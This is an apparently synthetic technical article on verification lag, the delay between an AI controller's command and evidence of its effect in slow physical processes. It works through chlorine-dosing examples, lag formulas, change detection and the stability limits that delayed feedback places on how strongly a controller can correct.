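# Verification Lag in Closed-Loop AI Control: When Slow Telemetry Makes Autonomous Action Unsafe

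## Feedback loops and the AI systems placed in them

Closed-loop control steers a physical process by measuring its results and using each measurement to adjust the next action. Central heating, cruise control, chemical plants and waterworks all rely on it. For most of its history, a simple formula or a human operator has chosen the actions, but in the 2020s engineers have begun to give that job to AI systems. Many of these processes respond slowly. A valve moves in seconds, but the instrument that shows whether the move was right may register nothing for half an hour, during which an AI system can issue several more commands.

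### The parts of a loop

The process is the physical thing under control, such as the air in a house. A sensor measures some quantity in it and sends the readings, called telemetry, to the controller, which is now usually software. The controller compares each reading with a target value, the setpoint, and calculates a response to the difference, called the error. An actuator, such as a valve, pump, heater or motor, carries out the response. Then the sensor measures again. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008), a widely used textbook, treats this cycle of sensing, computation and actuation as the central concept of control.

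A thermostat controls heating in a closed loop. It measures the room temperature, compares it with the dial setting, and switches the heating on or off according to the difference, called the error. A boiler on a timer runs in an open loop. It receives no temperature reading, so it burns for the same two hours whether the house is freezing or already warm. The closed loop corrects for things nobody planned for, such as an open window or an unusually cold night, because it responds to the error regardless of the cause.

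Åström and Murray describe feedback as reactive, which is a weakness because an error has to exist before any correction begins. They describe an alternative, feedforward, in which the controller measures a disturbance before it affects the process and acts in advance, as when a heating system turns up because the air outdoors has cooled. Feedforward depends on a good model of the process, because a poor one makes the correction the wrong size or mistimes it. Engineers often combine the two methods.

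The commonest controller in industry uses a formula called PID, short for proportional-integral-derivative. Its output $u$ is a sum of three terms computed from the error $e$:

$$u(t) = k_p\,e(t) + k_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + k_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The proportional term responds to the present error. The integral term adds up past errors, which removes the small persistent offset that a purely proportional controller tends to leave. When a car on cruise control slows on a hill, for example, the integral term grows until the speed recovers. The derivative term projects the error's current trend a short way into the future. The constants $k_p$, $k_i$ and $k_d$ set the weight of each term, and engineers tune them to the process. Åström and Murray, relying on a 2002 source, put PID's share of industrial control problems above 95%, though many of those controllers leave out the derivative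 term. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning systems, still describes PID as industry's most widely adopted controller and attributes this to its simplicity, robustness and low cost.

### Two kinds of slowness

Dead time is the interval after an action in which the measured quantity does not respond at all. When you turn a shower tap towards hot, for example, the water already in the pipe comes out first, as cold as before. EIT (2016), an Australian engineering college, gives this example and an industrial one, in which a feeder drops ore onto a conveyor belt and an instrument weighs it some distance along. The college describes the controller as "flying blind" until the ore reaches the instrument.

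The time constant is the time a gradual response takes, once the dead time has ended, to complete about 63% of its eventual change. This figure comes from the simplest gradual response, in which the fraction completed after a time $t$ is $1 - e^{-t/\tau}$. When $t$ equals the time constant $\tau$, that fraction is $1 - e^{-1}$, or about 0.632. The definition doesn't use the time to 100% because, in theory, the response never finishes.

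An electric cooking plate shows the effect. In *Chemical and Energy Process Engineering*, Skogestad calculates that a one-kilogram plate with 2,000 watts of heating would eventually rise 710 degrees Celsius above room temperature if left alone. Its time constant is 177.5 seconds, so it gains roughly 450 degrees in about three minutes. It completes 86% of the rise after two time constants and 98% after four, which is close to twelve minutes.

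When a process responds gradually, the readings start to move early, and a controller can estimate from the first movement where the process is heading. During dead time, a new action has not yet affected the readings, so the derivative term in a PID controller, which extrapolates trends, cannot anticipate the action's effect.

Most real processes have both a dead time and a time constant. A process with a dead time of 5 minutes and a time constant of 10 minutes shows nothing for 5 minutes, 63% of the change at 15 minutes and 98% at 45. The instrument can add its own delay. Skogestad found that a temperature probe had a time constant of about 0.3 seconds when he put it into a cup of coffee and about 7 seconds when he took it out into the air, because heat passes more slowly between metal and gas than between metal and liquid. He notes that in practice, an apparent single dead time is usually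 the sum of many small lags.

### What the AI does, and where it sits

Two kinds of AI system recur in work on physical control. The first is a program trained by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward. The program receives readings from the process, takes an action and gets a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, training adjusts the program so that its actions earn higher scores. For a cooling plant, the score might drop a little with every unit of electricity used and steeply when a room overheats. The program performs badly at first, so developers generally train it in a simulator before using it in the plant.

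A language-model agent, by contrast, is built around a large language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text to produce text. The agent also includes ordinary software that gives the model readings, instructions and documents, and converts some of its output into commands. Unlike a PID formula, the agent can use an equipment manual or an operator's note, but it may have had no training on the particular plant.

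Either kind can occupy one of three places. The most exposed is direct control, where the AI's output moves the equipment. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, announced that a reinforcement-learning program had run part of a chemical plant for 35 days. Staff had previously worked the valves by hand because neither PID nor more advanced conventional methods could manage those operations. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the plant's owner formally adopted the program after it had controlled a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by boiling point, for almost a year. Yokogawa (2025) described several such programs that "directly and autonomously control" the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company trained them on a simulator, then connected them to its existing control system so that the plant's safety functions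 still applied. Its initial figures show that the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and that operators intervened less often. These are a vendor's accounts of its own product, but they show that direct control by AI is in use outside the laboratory.

A more cautious arrangement, called supervisory control, keeps the conventional controllers in place and lets the AI change their setpoints. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings, run with the building-management company Trane Technologies. The program used roughly fifty observations of plant, weather and load to recommend setpoints, which the existing controllers then tracked. When it had no safe action available, it returned control to the building's standard operating sequence. *Narrow and Deep* (2026)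 describes a language-model agent in the same role at an industrial air-drying plant built from commercial equipment. The agent may change setpoints through a single software channel, and the plant's software limits the size of each step and the total change per hour, and enforces a wait between changes.

In the remaining arrangement, the AI advises and a person acts. The AI may explain an alarm, find the relevant page of a manual or propose a new setpoint for the operator to accept or reject. The evidence for language models is strongest in this arrangement. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) finds that their most credible roles in control are advising, explaining and supporting design. It finds more papers that claim direct or nearly direct control, but almost all of that work is still research. This is consistent with CISA's *Principles for the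 Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, which places language models mostly in business networks and predictive models closer to the machinery.

The boundaries are not sharp. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, who cover only reinforcement learning, identify four points where the program can attach to the control loop, including one where it only retunes the constants of a PID controller. They also observe that the physical loop stays the same whichever point an engineer picks. The choice determines how much authority the AI has and how many other mechanisms stand between its output and the equipment, but it does not change the length of the pipe or the heat capacity of the building. If an AI advises an operator about a process with 30 minutes of dead time, the operator still has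 to wait 30 minutes to find out whether the advice was good.

AI controllers do not necessarily act at a pace set by the process. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports a program that acted every 180 seconds on a real installation, an interval chosen because it favoured fast simulation and a simpler control problem. Those are sensible reasons, but they concern training. An interval that suits the simulator can be much shorter than the time the equipment takes to show the result of an action.

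### An illustration: chlorine in a water main

Suppose a waterworks kills microbes by adding chlorine at the start of a main that carries 120 cubic metres of water an hour. An analyser 30 minutes downstream measures the chlorine concentration. An AI system receives the readings and may change the dose every 10 minutes. It chooses a setpoint, in milligrams of chlorine per litre of water, and a conventional controller adjusts the dosing pump to deliver that dose.

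At that flow, 2 cubic metres pass the pump every minute, so the stretch of main between the pump and the analyser holds 60 cubic metres, and another 20 enter it in each 10-minute interval. Raising the dose by 1 milligram per litre, or 1 gram per cubic metre, adds 120 grams of chlorine an hour, and 60 grams are in the main before any of the affected water reaches the analyser.

If the AI raises the dose at noon, the pump speeds up within seconds, and its controller can confirm the new rate almost at once. This confirms that the dose was delivered, but not that it was right. Until 12:30, the analyser still measures water that passed the pump before noon. The AI may change the dose again at 12:10 and 12:20, using readings that don't reflect the noon change. The first affected water arrives just as the AI makes its 12:30 decision. Verification lag, the time from issuing an action to having enough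 evidence to tell whether it was wrong, therefore cannot be shorter than 30 minutes in this main, and one reading may not be enough evidence.

The illustration is simpler than any real main. It treats the water as a column that moves without mixing, so the whole delay is dead time, and it ignores the chlorine used up on the way and the time the analyser needs. It also assumes a steady flow, but in a real network the speed of the water depends on customer demand, so a surge of chlorine travels faster at some hours than at others (Monsia, Young and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*).

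Their study used a process modelled on natural selection to develop neural networks that controlled chlorine in a simulated water network with five injection points, 17 chlorine sensors and flow measurements at two pipes. The simulation moved in five-minute steps over three days, and contamination occasionally entered at times and places that no sensor showed directly. The resulting controllers outperformed a standard reinforcement-learning method. The researchers explain that they worked only in simulation because working water systems are too critical to experiment on. Practical trials have begun to follow in wastewater treatment, where Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning* reports a project to test machine-learning control of disinfection with chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia, at full scale.

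Better software does not remove the half hour that water spends in the main. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that a correct estimate may be useless for control if it arrives too late. In the illustration, 60 cubic metres of water have received the noon dose or a later one before the first reading of the noon dose arrives. A closed loop corrects errors that its sensors have measured. Between noon and 12:30 the sensors have measured nothing of the new dose, so the loop is open for that dose and feedback cannot protect the process from an error in it.

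## What verification lag is and how to measure it

Verification lag is the wait between an action and enough evidence to judge it. The phrase has no standard technical usage. The nearest established term is "verification latency", from research on programs that learn from a stream of data. Such a program predicts a label for each item, such as "fraudulent" for a payment, and receives the correct label later. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) defines verification latency as the time between the arrival of an item and the arrival of its label. If the label never arrives, the latency is infinite.

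These waits can also be long outside physical processes. Fraud can take weeks to confirm, as Prati and de Faria (2026) note in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) reports an earlier finding that software defects took between one day and more than 11 years to be found. But a wrong valve setting, unlike a wrong prediction, keeps changing the process while the error goes undetected.

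Verification lag is the time between the AI sending a command and there being enough evidence to verify its effect. How much evidence is enough depends on the smallest error that matters and on how much risk of a wrong verdict the operator will accept. A lag measurement means little unless both are reported with it.

### What the wait consists of

After the command, the actuator has to move, and dead time passes before the process starts to respond gradually. An instrument then has to take a sample and analyse it, which takes seconds for a thermometer and hours for some laboratory tests. Once the reading reaches the controller, the controller or a person has to distinguish the change from noise, the random scatter in the readings.

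Sampling and analysis alone can take minutes. According to a checklist from the Iowa Department of Natural Resources, water should spend less than one minute in the line that feeds a chlorine analyser. *Accurate Chlorine Measurement for Water Quality Monitoring*, a guide from the manufacturer Hach, lists one analyser with a 2.5-minute cycle. If analysis takes the whole cycle, a change that just misses one sample could take six minutes to produce a reading: one in the line, 2.5 waiting for the next sample and 2.5 in analysis.

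*Optimizing Control Chain Latency in Liquid Cooled Data Center* (2026) traces the chain of delays in cooling a data centre with water. One water loop carries heat from the servers to a heat exchanger, and a second carries it to a cooling tower. The chain begins when the building's control system detects a surge in computing load, continues through network transmission, a decision, a command and the movement of a valve, pump or fan, and ends with a slow change in water temperature. Verification lag includes only the delays after the command, since the earlier sensing and deciding delay the action itself.

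The direct way to measure the lag is a step test, in which an engineer changes one action by a known amount, holds everything else steady and times how long the readings take to respond. The data-centre researchers did this in a simulation of their plant. The table gives their results for the temperature of the water supplied to the servers after they changed each actuator by 40% of its maximum setting.

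| Actuator | Delay until 2% of the change | Time constant after that | Time to 99.6% of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | 37.7 s | 2.0 s | 41 s |
| Pump | 38.7 s | 13.4 s | 69 s |
| Cooling-tower fan | 42.8 s | 76.9 s | 776 s |

The initial delays are almost equal, but the fan takes nearly 19 times as long as the valve to show its full effect. The fan changes how much heat the tower removes, and that change must pass through the water in the outer loop and the heat exchanger before it reaches the servers' supply.

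Verification lag depends on the standard of evidence as well as the equipment. The researchers chose 99.6% because the servers are expensive and need a stable supply temperature. When they relaxed the requirement to 95%, the fan's time fell from 776 seconds to 404, while the valve's stayed at about 41. A stricter standard adds little lag when dead time makes up most of the response, but it can nearly double the lag when the response is gradual.

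The researchers checked their simulation against the real plant only under valve control, so the fan's simulated times have no matching plant test. The valve's simulated times may be too short. The equipment list gives the installed valve an actuation time of 90 seconds. If that is the time for full travel, a 70% step would take 63 seconds, but the simulated plant settled about 41 seconds after such a step.

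### Deriving the recognition time

A simple model of a slow process combines one dead time with one time constant. In the form that APMonitor's *First Order Plus Dead Time (FOPDT)* gives, with the symbols changed, it is

$$T\,\frac{dy}{dt} = -y(t) + K\,u(t-D)$$

Here $y$ is the change in the measured quantity, $u$ is the action, $K$ is the eventual effect of one unit of action, $D$ is the dead time and $T$ is the time constant. For a single step, the solution is the exponential curve in Toronto Metropolitan University's online control textbook, shifted by the dead time:

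$$y(t) = A\left(1 - e^{-(t-D)/T}\right) \quad \text{for } t \ge D$$

Let $A$ be the final effect of an error, meaning the difference between what the sensor will eventually read and what it would have read after the right action. Let $h$ be the detection threshold, the smallest difference that the controller can reliably distinguish from noise. The error becomes recognisable when $y$ reaches $h$. Setting $y(t) = h$ gives $e^{-(t-D)/T} = 1 - h/A$, and taking logarithms gives the lag:

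$$t_{\text{lag}} = D + T\,\ln\frac{1}{1 - h/A}$$

The formula holds only if $A$ is larger than $h$, because a smaller error never crosses the threshold. If sampling, analysis and transmission take appreciable time, that time adds to $D$.

Suppose that the waterworks main now empties into a well-stirred tank of 120 cubic metres and that the analyser measures the water leaving it. At a flow of 120 cubic metres an hour, the tank has a time constant of 60 minutes. The dead time in the main is still 30 minutes, and the detection threshold is 0.1 milligrams per litre. At noon the AI sets the dose too high and leaves it there. The table shows when the analyser detects the error and, by then, how many further chances the AI has had to change the dose and how much surplus chlorine the pump has added.

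| Size of the error | Verification lag | Further decisions by then | Surplus chlorine by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 mg/L | 36 min | 3 | 73 g |
| 0.5 mg/L | 43 min | 4 | 43 g |
| 0.2 mg/L | 72 min | 7 | 29 g |
| 0.15 mg/L | 96 min | 9 | 29 g |
| 0.11 mg/L | 174 min | 17 | 38 g |
| Below 0.1 mg/L | never | no limit | no limit |

Small errors therefore take the longest to verify. This is tolerable where harm depends on the peak concentration, because the errors that stay hidden longest raise it the least, but less so where harm accumulates. An error of 0.11 milligrams per litre adds more surplus chlorine before it is detected than an error of 0.2 does, and an error just under the threshold can continue indefinitely.

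The formula also determines how long readings have to look normal before an operator can treat an action as correct. Researchers on software defects face the same problem, because a change to a program may contain no defect. They count a change as clean if nobody finds a defect within a set waiting period. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* quotes work that recommends 90 days as a good compromise. In the illustration, if the smallest error that matters is 0.15 milligrams per litre, the wait is 96 minutes. If errors below 0.1 matter, no wait is long enough with that analyser.

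Real processes can be slower than the formula predicts. For the cooling-tower fan, it predicts that 95% of the change will take $42.8 + 76.9 \ln 20$, or 273 seconds, but the simulation took 404. The formula uses a single time constant fitted to the early part of the response, so it misses the slow final approach. The researchers describe this simplified model as explanatory rather than precise. The mismatch matters most for small errors, which become visible only late in the response.

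### Recognising a change amid noise

The threshold $h$ reduces a statistical problem to one number. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with simulated readings whose average shifts at reading 500 by a tenth of their standard deviation, which is too little to see by eye. CUSUM, a method that accumulates evidence from successive readings, raised an alarm 60 readings after the shift. Halving the alarm threshold would have given an earlier warning, but it would also have set off a false alarm at reading 112.

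There is a limit to how far better statistics can help. For rare false alarms, Xie and colleagues give a lower bound on the average detection delay, counted in readings. It is approximately $\ln(1/\alpha)$ divided by a measure of how much the distribution of readings has changed, where $\alpha$ is the rate of false alarms. For independent readings with normally distributed scatter of standard deviation $\sigma$, and a shift of size $\delta$, that measure is $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$, so

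$$n \gtrsim \frac{2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

A shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect. If the operator accepts one false alarm per 1,000 readings, detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes about 14 readings, and detecting a shift of half that size takes about 55. With a reading every 2.5 minutes, that is about 35 minutes and 2 hours 20 minutes, respectively. Cruder methods take longer. For example, a rule that compares only the latest reading with a fixed limit ignores earlier readings. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) warns that simplifying the method can bring "unacceptable delays" when the change is small.

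Calibration sets another limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Drinking Water Instrumentation Data Integrity Checklists* (2022) allows a calibration check to differ from the expected value by up to 15%. At 1 milligram per litre, that is 0.15 milligrams per litre, so the illustration's threshold of 0.1 is not pessimistic. A constant calibration error does not hide a change in the readings, but it leaves the operator unsure whether the new level is the right one, and averaging more readings does not remove the error.

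### Similar delays with other causes

Model inference time, the time an AI takes to compute its output, comes before the command is issued. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* reports about 2 seconds per control step for a language-model system that controls chillers, which is fast enough for loops that run over minutes but too slow for those that cycle in under a second. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, treat inference time as a delay within the control loop because the output relies on measurements taken before the computation began, which engineers call stale state. A faster model reduces this staleness, but in the illustration an overdose of 0.5 milligrams per litre still takes 43 minutes to show.

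Network latency, the time a message takes to cross a network, is one component of verification lag. It is usually a minor one in a slow process. For example, a faster connection would not noticeably shorten the wait for a tank to mix.

Delayed rewards complicate training because a reinforcement-learning program has difficulty identifying which action earned a reward that arrives many steps later. A simulator can run through a day of plant operation in seconds, so a long simulated delay may involve hardly any real waiting. In the plant, the same delay passes in real time while water flows to customers.

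A backlog of human reviews can also delay a verdict. MIT Sloan reports that checking AI systems' work will often take longer as they take on longer and riskier tasks. Adding reviewers can clear the backlog but won't make the evidence arrive sooner.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar term, "control lag", as the number of steps between the harness detecting an anomaly, such as a failed command, and a correction reaching the model. The harness is the software around a language model that gives it information, carries out its commands and checks its output. Control lag starts at detection, where verification lag ends.

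*Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a gap more similar to verification lag. Its agents issued commands to a simulated cluster of servers, where tasks took 35 to 55 seconds on average, and had to decide how long to wait before checking on them. Each check returned only "pending" or "done". "Done" is a read-back, which confirms that the equipment stored or carried out a command. Verification lag also includes the wait for the physical result.

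### Hard cases

A slow process takes a long time to verify even when its sensors are fast. In the air-drying plant described in *Narrow and Deep*, a server logs every measurement about every 15 seconds, but the test chamber's temperature has a time constant of about three hours. A language-model agent tried to raise that temperature in six live runs. In the four that succeeded, the temperature took 57 to 65 minutes from the first command to enter its target band, and the server logged well over 200 readings in that time. Part of the wait arose because *Narrow and Deep* judged success by a 30-minute moving average. Frequent readings help a controller average out noise and detect when the temperature starts to change, but they do not speed up the warming itself.

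The opposite case is a slow laboratory test on a fast process. Suppose the waterworks installs a second analyser close to the pump. EPA suggests a distance of ten pipe diameters for the chlorine to mix in turbulent flow. In a main 30 centimetres wide, that is 3 metres, which the water covers in about six seconds. The operator then knows the concentration at that point within minutes. Finding out whether the dose has killed the bacteria takes longer, because a laboratory may need about a day to grow a culture from a sample. If staff collect one sample each morning and the dose changes just after collection, the result for the new dose arrives almost two days later. One action can therefore have several verification lags, depending on what the operator needs to know.

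A disturbance can completely hide an error. Suppose that at noon the AI raises the dose by 0.5 milligrams per litre too much, and at the same moment organic matter enters the source water and starts consuming exactly that amount. The analyser shows no change. Su (2026), in *Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements*, observes that an agent in this position may infer either that its action had no observable effect or that the feedback is delayed or masked; the flat reading is consistent with both.

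If the organic matter stops at three o'clock, the surplus chlorine becomes recognisable at 3:43. The lag is then 3 hours 43 minutes, not the 43 minutes given by the formula, which assumed that nothing else had changed. The time before three counts towards the lag even though the dose happened to keep the water on target until then, because the AI had no evidence of the organic matter and would have had no reason to lower the dose when it stopped. A step test under steady conditions misses such cases, so an operator should treat its result as closer to the shortest lag than to the longest.

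## How late feedback makes corrections overshoot

A controller that works from old measurements can correct the same error several times. Each correction is reasonable given the reading behind it, but together they overshoot and leave an error in the opposite direction, which the controller again corrects late. The length of the delay and the correction gain, which is the fraction of an observed error that the controller tries to remove in one step, determine whether these swings shrink or grow.

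### Correcting one error four times

Without the tank, the analyser in the waterworks illustration again measures water straight from the main. The dose has been right all morning, but at noon the AI sets it 1 milligram per litre too high. The water takes half an hour to travel through the main and a few minutes to analyse, so the AI can't respond to the mistake until its 12:40 decision.

Suppose the AI follows a simple rule: every 10 minutes it takes the latest reading and changes the current dose by a fixed fraction of the error. If $x(t)$ is the error in the dose at step $t$, then

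$$x(t+1) = x(t) - b\,x(t-d)$$

where $b$ is the correction gain and $d$ is the delay in steps. Here $d$ is 3, because the dose set at 12:40 starts from the 12:30 dose and subtracts a fraction of the error in the noon dose. The table gives the error in milligrams per litre for three gains.

| Time | $b = 0.1$ | $b = 0.3$ | $b = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 to 12:30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12:40 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
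| 12:50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 13:00 | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| 13:10 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −1.40 |
| 13:20 | 0.51 | −0.41 | −1.64 |
| 13:30 | 0.43 | −0.53 | −1.52 |
| 13:40 | 0.36 | −0.56 | −1.04 |
| 13:50 | 0.30 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| 14:00 | 0.25 | −0.38 | 0.78 |
| 14:10 | 0.21 | −0.22 | 1.70 |
| 14:20 | 0.17 | −0.05 | 2.32 |
| 14:30 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 2.44 |
| 14:40 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.97 |
| 14:50 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
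| 15:00 | 0.08 | 0.29 | −0.44 |
| 15:10 | 0.06 | 0.26 | −1.90 |
| 15:20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −3.09 |
| 15:30 | 0.04 | 0.12 | −3.66 |

With a gain of 0.3, the AI lowers the dose by 0.3 at 12:40. The readings at 12:50, 13:00 and 13:10 still show the full error because they describe water dosed 40 minutes earlier, before that correction. By 13:10 the AI has made four corrections of 0.3 for an error of 1, so the dose is 0.2 too low. It keeps lowering the dose until 13:40 because the readings until then, though accurate, describe water that had too much chlorine.

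The swings at this gain die out, each about half the size of the last. With a gain of 0.6, the four corrections add up to 2.4, and each swing is about one and a half times the size of the last. An operator who looked only at the 12:40 and 12:50 doses would probably prefer the higher gain because it reduces the error faster.

A gain of 0.1 never overshoots, and the error settles within 0.1 milligrams per litre at 14:50, compared with 16:50 for a gain of 0.3. With this delay, avoiding overshoot requires a gain below about 0.105. A gain of 0.25 overshoots because, after four corrections of 0.25 that together remove exactly the original error, the readings at 13:20 still show an error of 0.75, and the AI lowers the dose again.

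### The stability limit

The errors die out only if

$$0 < b < 2\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{4d+2}\right)$$

The limit comes from the borderline case, in which the error oscillates forever without growing or shrinking. Let each step advance the oscillation by an angle $\theta$. The largest change from one step to the next is then $2\sin(\theta/2)$ times the amplitude. Every change is a correction of $b$ times an earlier error, so $b$ must equal $2\sin(\theta/2)$. Each change must also have the opposite sign to the error $d$ steps earlier. The slowest oscillation that satisfies this has $\theta = \pi/(2d+1)$, and substituting this into $b = 2\sin(\theta/2)$ gives the limit. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) gives a full proof and credits the general stability region to a 1994 paper by Kuruklis.

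| Delay $d$ in steps | Largest stable gain $b$ | Length of one full swing at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 steps |
| 1 | 1 | 6 steps |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 steps |
| 3 | 0.445 | 14 steps |
| 10 | about 0.15 | 42 steps |

With no delay, a controller can make corrections of nearly twice the error at each step and still converge. One step of delay halves that limit. With three steps of delay, correcting by 0.3 of the error is below the limit and correcting by 0.6 is above it, as the illustration showed.

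Because decisions come at fixed times, a few minutes of analysis can delay feedback by a whole step. If the analyser gave its reading instantly, the 12:30 decision would already reflect the effect of the noon dose. The delay would be two steps instead of three, which would make a loop with a gain of 0.6 just stable instead of unstable, although its swings would take many hours to fade.

Acting more often makes overshoot worse unless the gain falls too. If the AI changed the dose every minute, the half-hour delay in the main would last 30 steps or more, and the limit on the gain would be about 0.05. An AI that tried to remove only 10% of the error each minute would therefore make the swings grow.

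A gain that is safe by day can become unsafe at night, when demand is lower. If demand falls from 120 to 72 cubic metres an hour, water takes 50 minutes to travel the main. The delay rises to five steps and the limit on the gain falls to 0.285, so the unchanged gain of 0.3 becomes unstable.

For a controller that acts continuously, the corresponding equation is $dx/dt = -k\,x(t-D)$, where $k$ is the gain per unit of time and $D$ is the delay. It is stable if

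$$kD < \frac{\pi}{2} \approx 1.57$$

At this limit, the delay is exactly a quarter of the swing's period. Itkin describes the step-by-step limit as the counterpart of a continuous result by Olfati-Saber and Murray. The two limits nearly agree for long delays. For a delay of ten steps, the limit on $b(d + \tfrac{1}{2})$ is 1.57.

### Phase lag and delay margin

Engineers usually analyse delay by looking at how a loop responds to swings of different frequencies. A pure delay makes a swing arrive later without changing its size. The notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give this shift, called phase lag, as the swing's frequency multiplied by the delay. A half-hour delay is an eighth of a cycle for a four-hour swing, but half a cycle for a one-hour swing. When a correction arrives half a cycle late, the error has already reversed, so the correction adds to it.

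The delay is rarely the only source of lag. The AI in the illustration adjusts its dose from the current level, so its corrections accumulate, and this accumulation alone puts the dose a quarter of a cycle behind. That leaves only another quarter of a cycle for the delay, so the limit above is a quarter of the period.

The phase margin is the extra lag a loop can take before it becomes unstable, measured at the frequency where a swing comes back round the loop at its original size. Dividing the phase margin, in radians, by that frequency gives the delay margin, which is the same limit expressed as time. *Delay and delay margin*, a page of online control-course notes, gives the example of a loop with a phase margin of 100 degrees at 0.5 radians per second, which tolerates 3.49 seconds of added delay. Multiplying the gain by ten raises the frequency to 5 radians per second and cuts the phase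 margin to about 85 degrees, so the delay margin falls to 0.296 seconds. The delay margin shrinks mainly because the loop now responds to faster swings, for which the same delay is a larger part of a cycle.

In the chlorine illustration, the loop with a gain of 0.3 has a delay margin of about 17 minutes. The night-time slowdown adds 20.

A loop can also have an infinite delay margin, meaning that no added delay can make it unstable. In another example on the same page, the process settles by itself and the correction is so weak that every swing comes back smaller. If a process does not diverge on its own, a weak enough correction can always keep the loop stable, but it will correct errors slowly.

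### Processes that run away by themselves

In a process that is unstable by itself, an uncorrected error grows faster as it gets larger, so a weak or late correction may never catch up. A wrong chlorine dose, by contrast, stays the same until somebody changes it. "Respect the Unstable" (Stein, 2003) illustrates this instability with a stick balanced upright on the hand. The stick's tilt grows roughly as $e^{pt}$, where $p = \sqrt{g/L}$, $g$ is the acceleration of gravity and $L$ is the stick's length. A shorter stick falls faster, but people's reactions don't speed up to match, so they can balance a long stick easily but can't balance a very short one.

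Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, proved that this difficulty sets a ceiling. They considered all linear controllers whose rules do not change over time, and asked how much delay the best of them could tolerate. The answer is finite whenever the process has a growing error of this kind, or a swing that keeps going by itself. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, restate the result in a form that, for a single growth rate $p$, reduces to

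$$D_{\max} = \frac{2}{p}$$

The longest feedback delay at which a controller can balance a one-metre stick is 0.64 seconds, and tuning cannot raise this limit. An uncorrected error grows by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, in that time. Some processes have a lower limit because they first respond in the wrong direction, so early readings mislead the controller.

Even the $2/p$ ceiling is optimistic. In Middleton and Miller's worked example, the controllers that came close to it could tolerate very little change in gain, so a small error in estimating how strongly the process responds would have destabilised them. The ceiling also doesn't strictly bind a learned controller. Middleton and Miller point out that controllers whose rules vary over time can, in theory, achieve any delay margin, and a neural network need not be linear either.

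A limit that does bind it follows from another of Stein's points, that real actuators have limited strength. Suppose an actuator can push an error back at a rate of at most $U$. An error of size $x$ grows at a rate of $px$, so no controller of any kind can recover once $x$ exceeds $U/p$. If the first evidence arrives after a delay $D$, the error has by then grown by a factor of $e^{pD}$, and it must have started below

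$$\frac{U}{p}\,e^{-pD}$$

With a delay of $2/p$, the largest recoverable error is about 14% of what it would be with no delay. With twice that delay it is under 2%.

Stein uses the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, to show how little room a fast-growing error can leave a controller. The aircraft's errors grew at a rate of up to 6 per second, about the same as for a balanced stick one foot long. Flexing of the airframe and the sampling rate of the computers limited reliable control to frequencies below roughly 40 radians per second. Stein calculated that, with the performance the designers wanted, any controller would have to amplify some disturbances by a factor of at least 1.75. A practical version of the design had a phase margin of 35 degrees, below the 45 that military specifications required, so the aircraft needed a special exemption to fly. Several teams using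 advanced design software didn't notice the problem until late in the project. Stein's rule of thumb is that reliable control should extend to at least ten times the growth rate.

The same plant can be stable in one condition and unstable in another. The Chernobyl reactor was stable at full power, but at low power more steam strengthened the nuclear reaction, which made more steam. On the night of the 1986 accident, the operators were running the reactor at low power, against its rules. Stein, who calls his interpretation very simplified, estimates from the final power rise a growth rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, which puts the $2/p$ ceiling at 1 to 1.3 seconds. The power controller drove in all three available banks of control rods at full speed, but their effect was too small and too slow. A delay margin measured at full load is no evidence about what happens during start-up or shutdown.

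### Late verification among language-model agents

Itkin applied the mathematics of delayed correction to groups of language-model agents that debate a question while a verifier checks their claims. The verifier needs time to find evidence, so its corrections respond to what an agent believed some rounds ago. In the model, each agent's belief is a number, and the agent's error is that number's distance from the truth. In every round, an agent moves towards its neighbours' beliefs and receives a correction proportional to its old error. Faulty agents may add a constant pull. Some agents always hold the true value.

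The network's equation splits into separate ones, each of the form

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) - b\,x(t-d)$$

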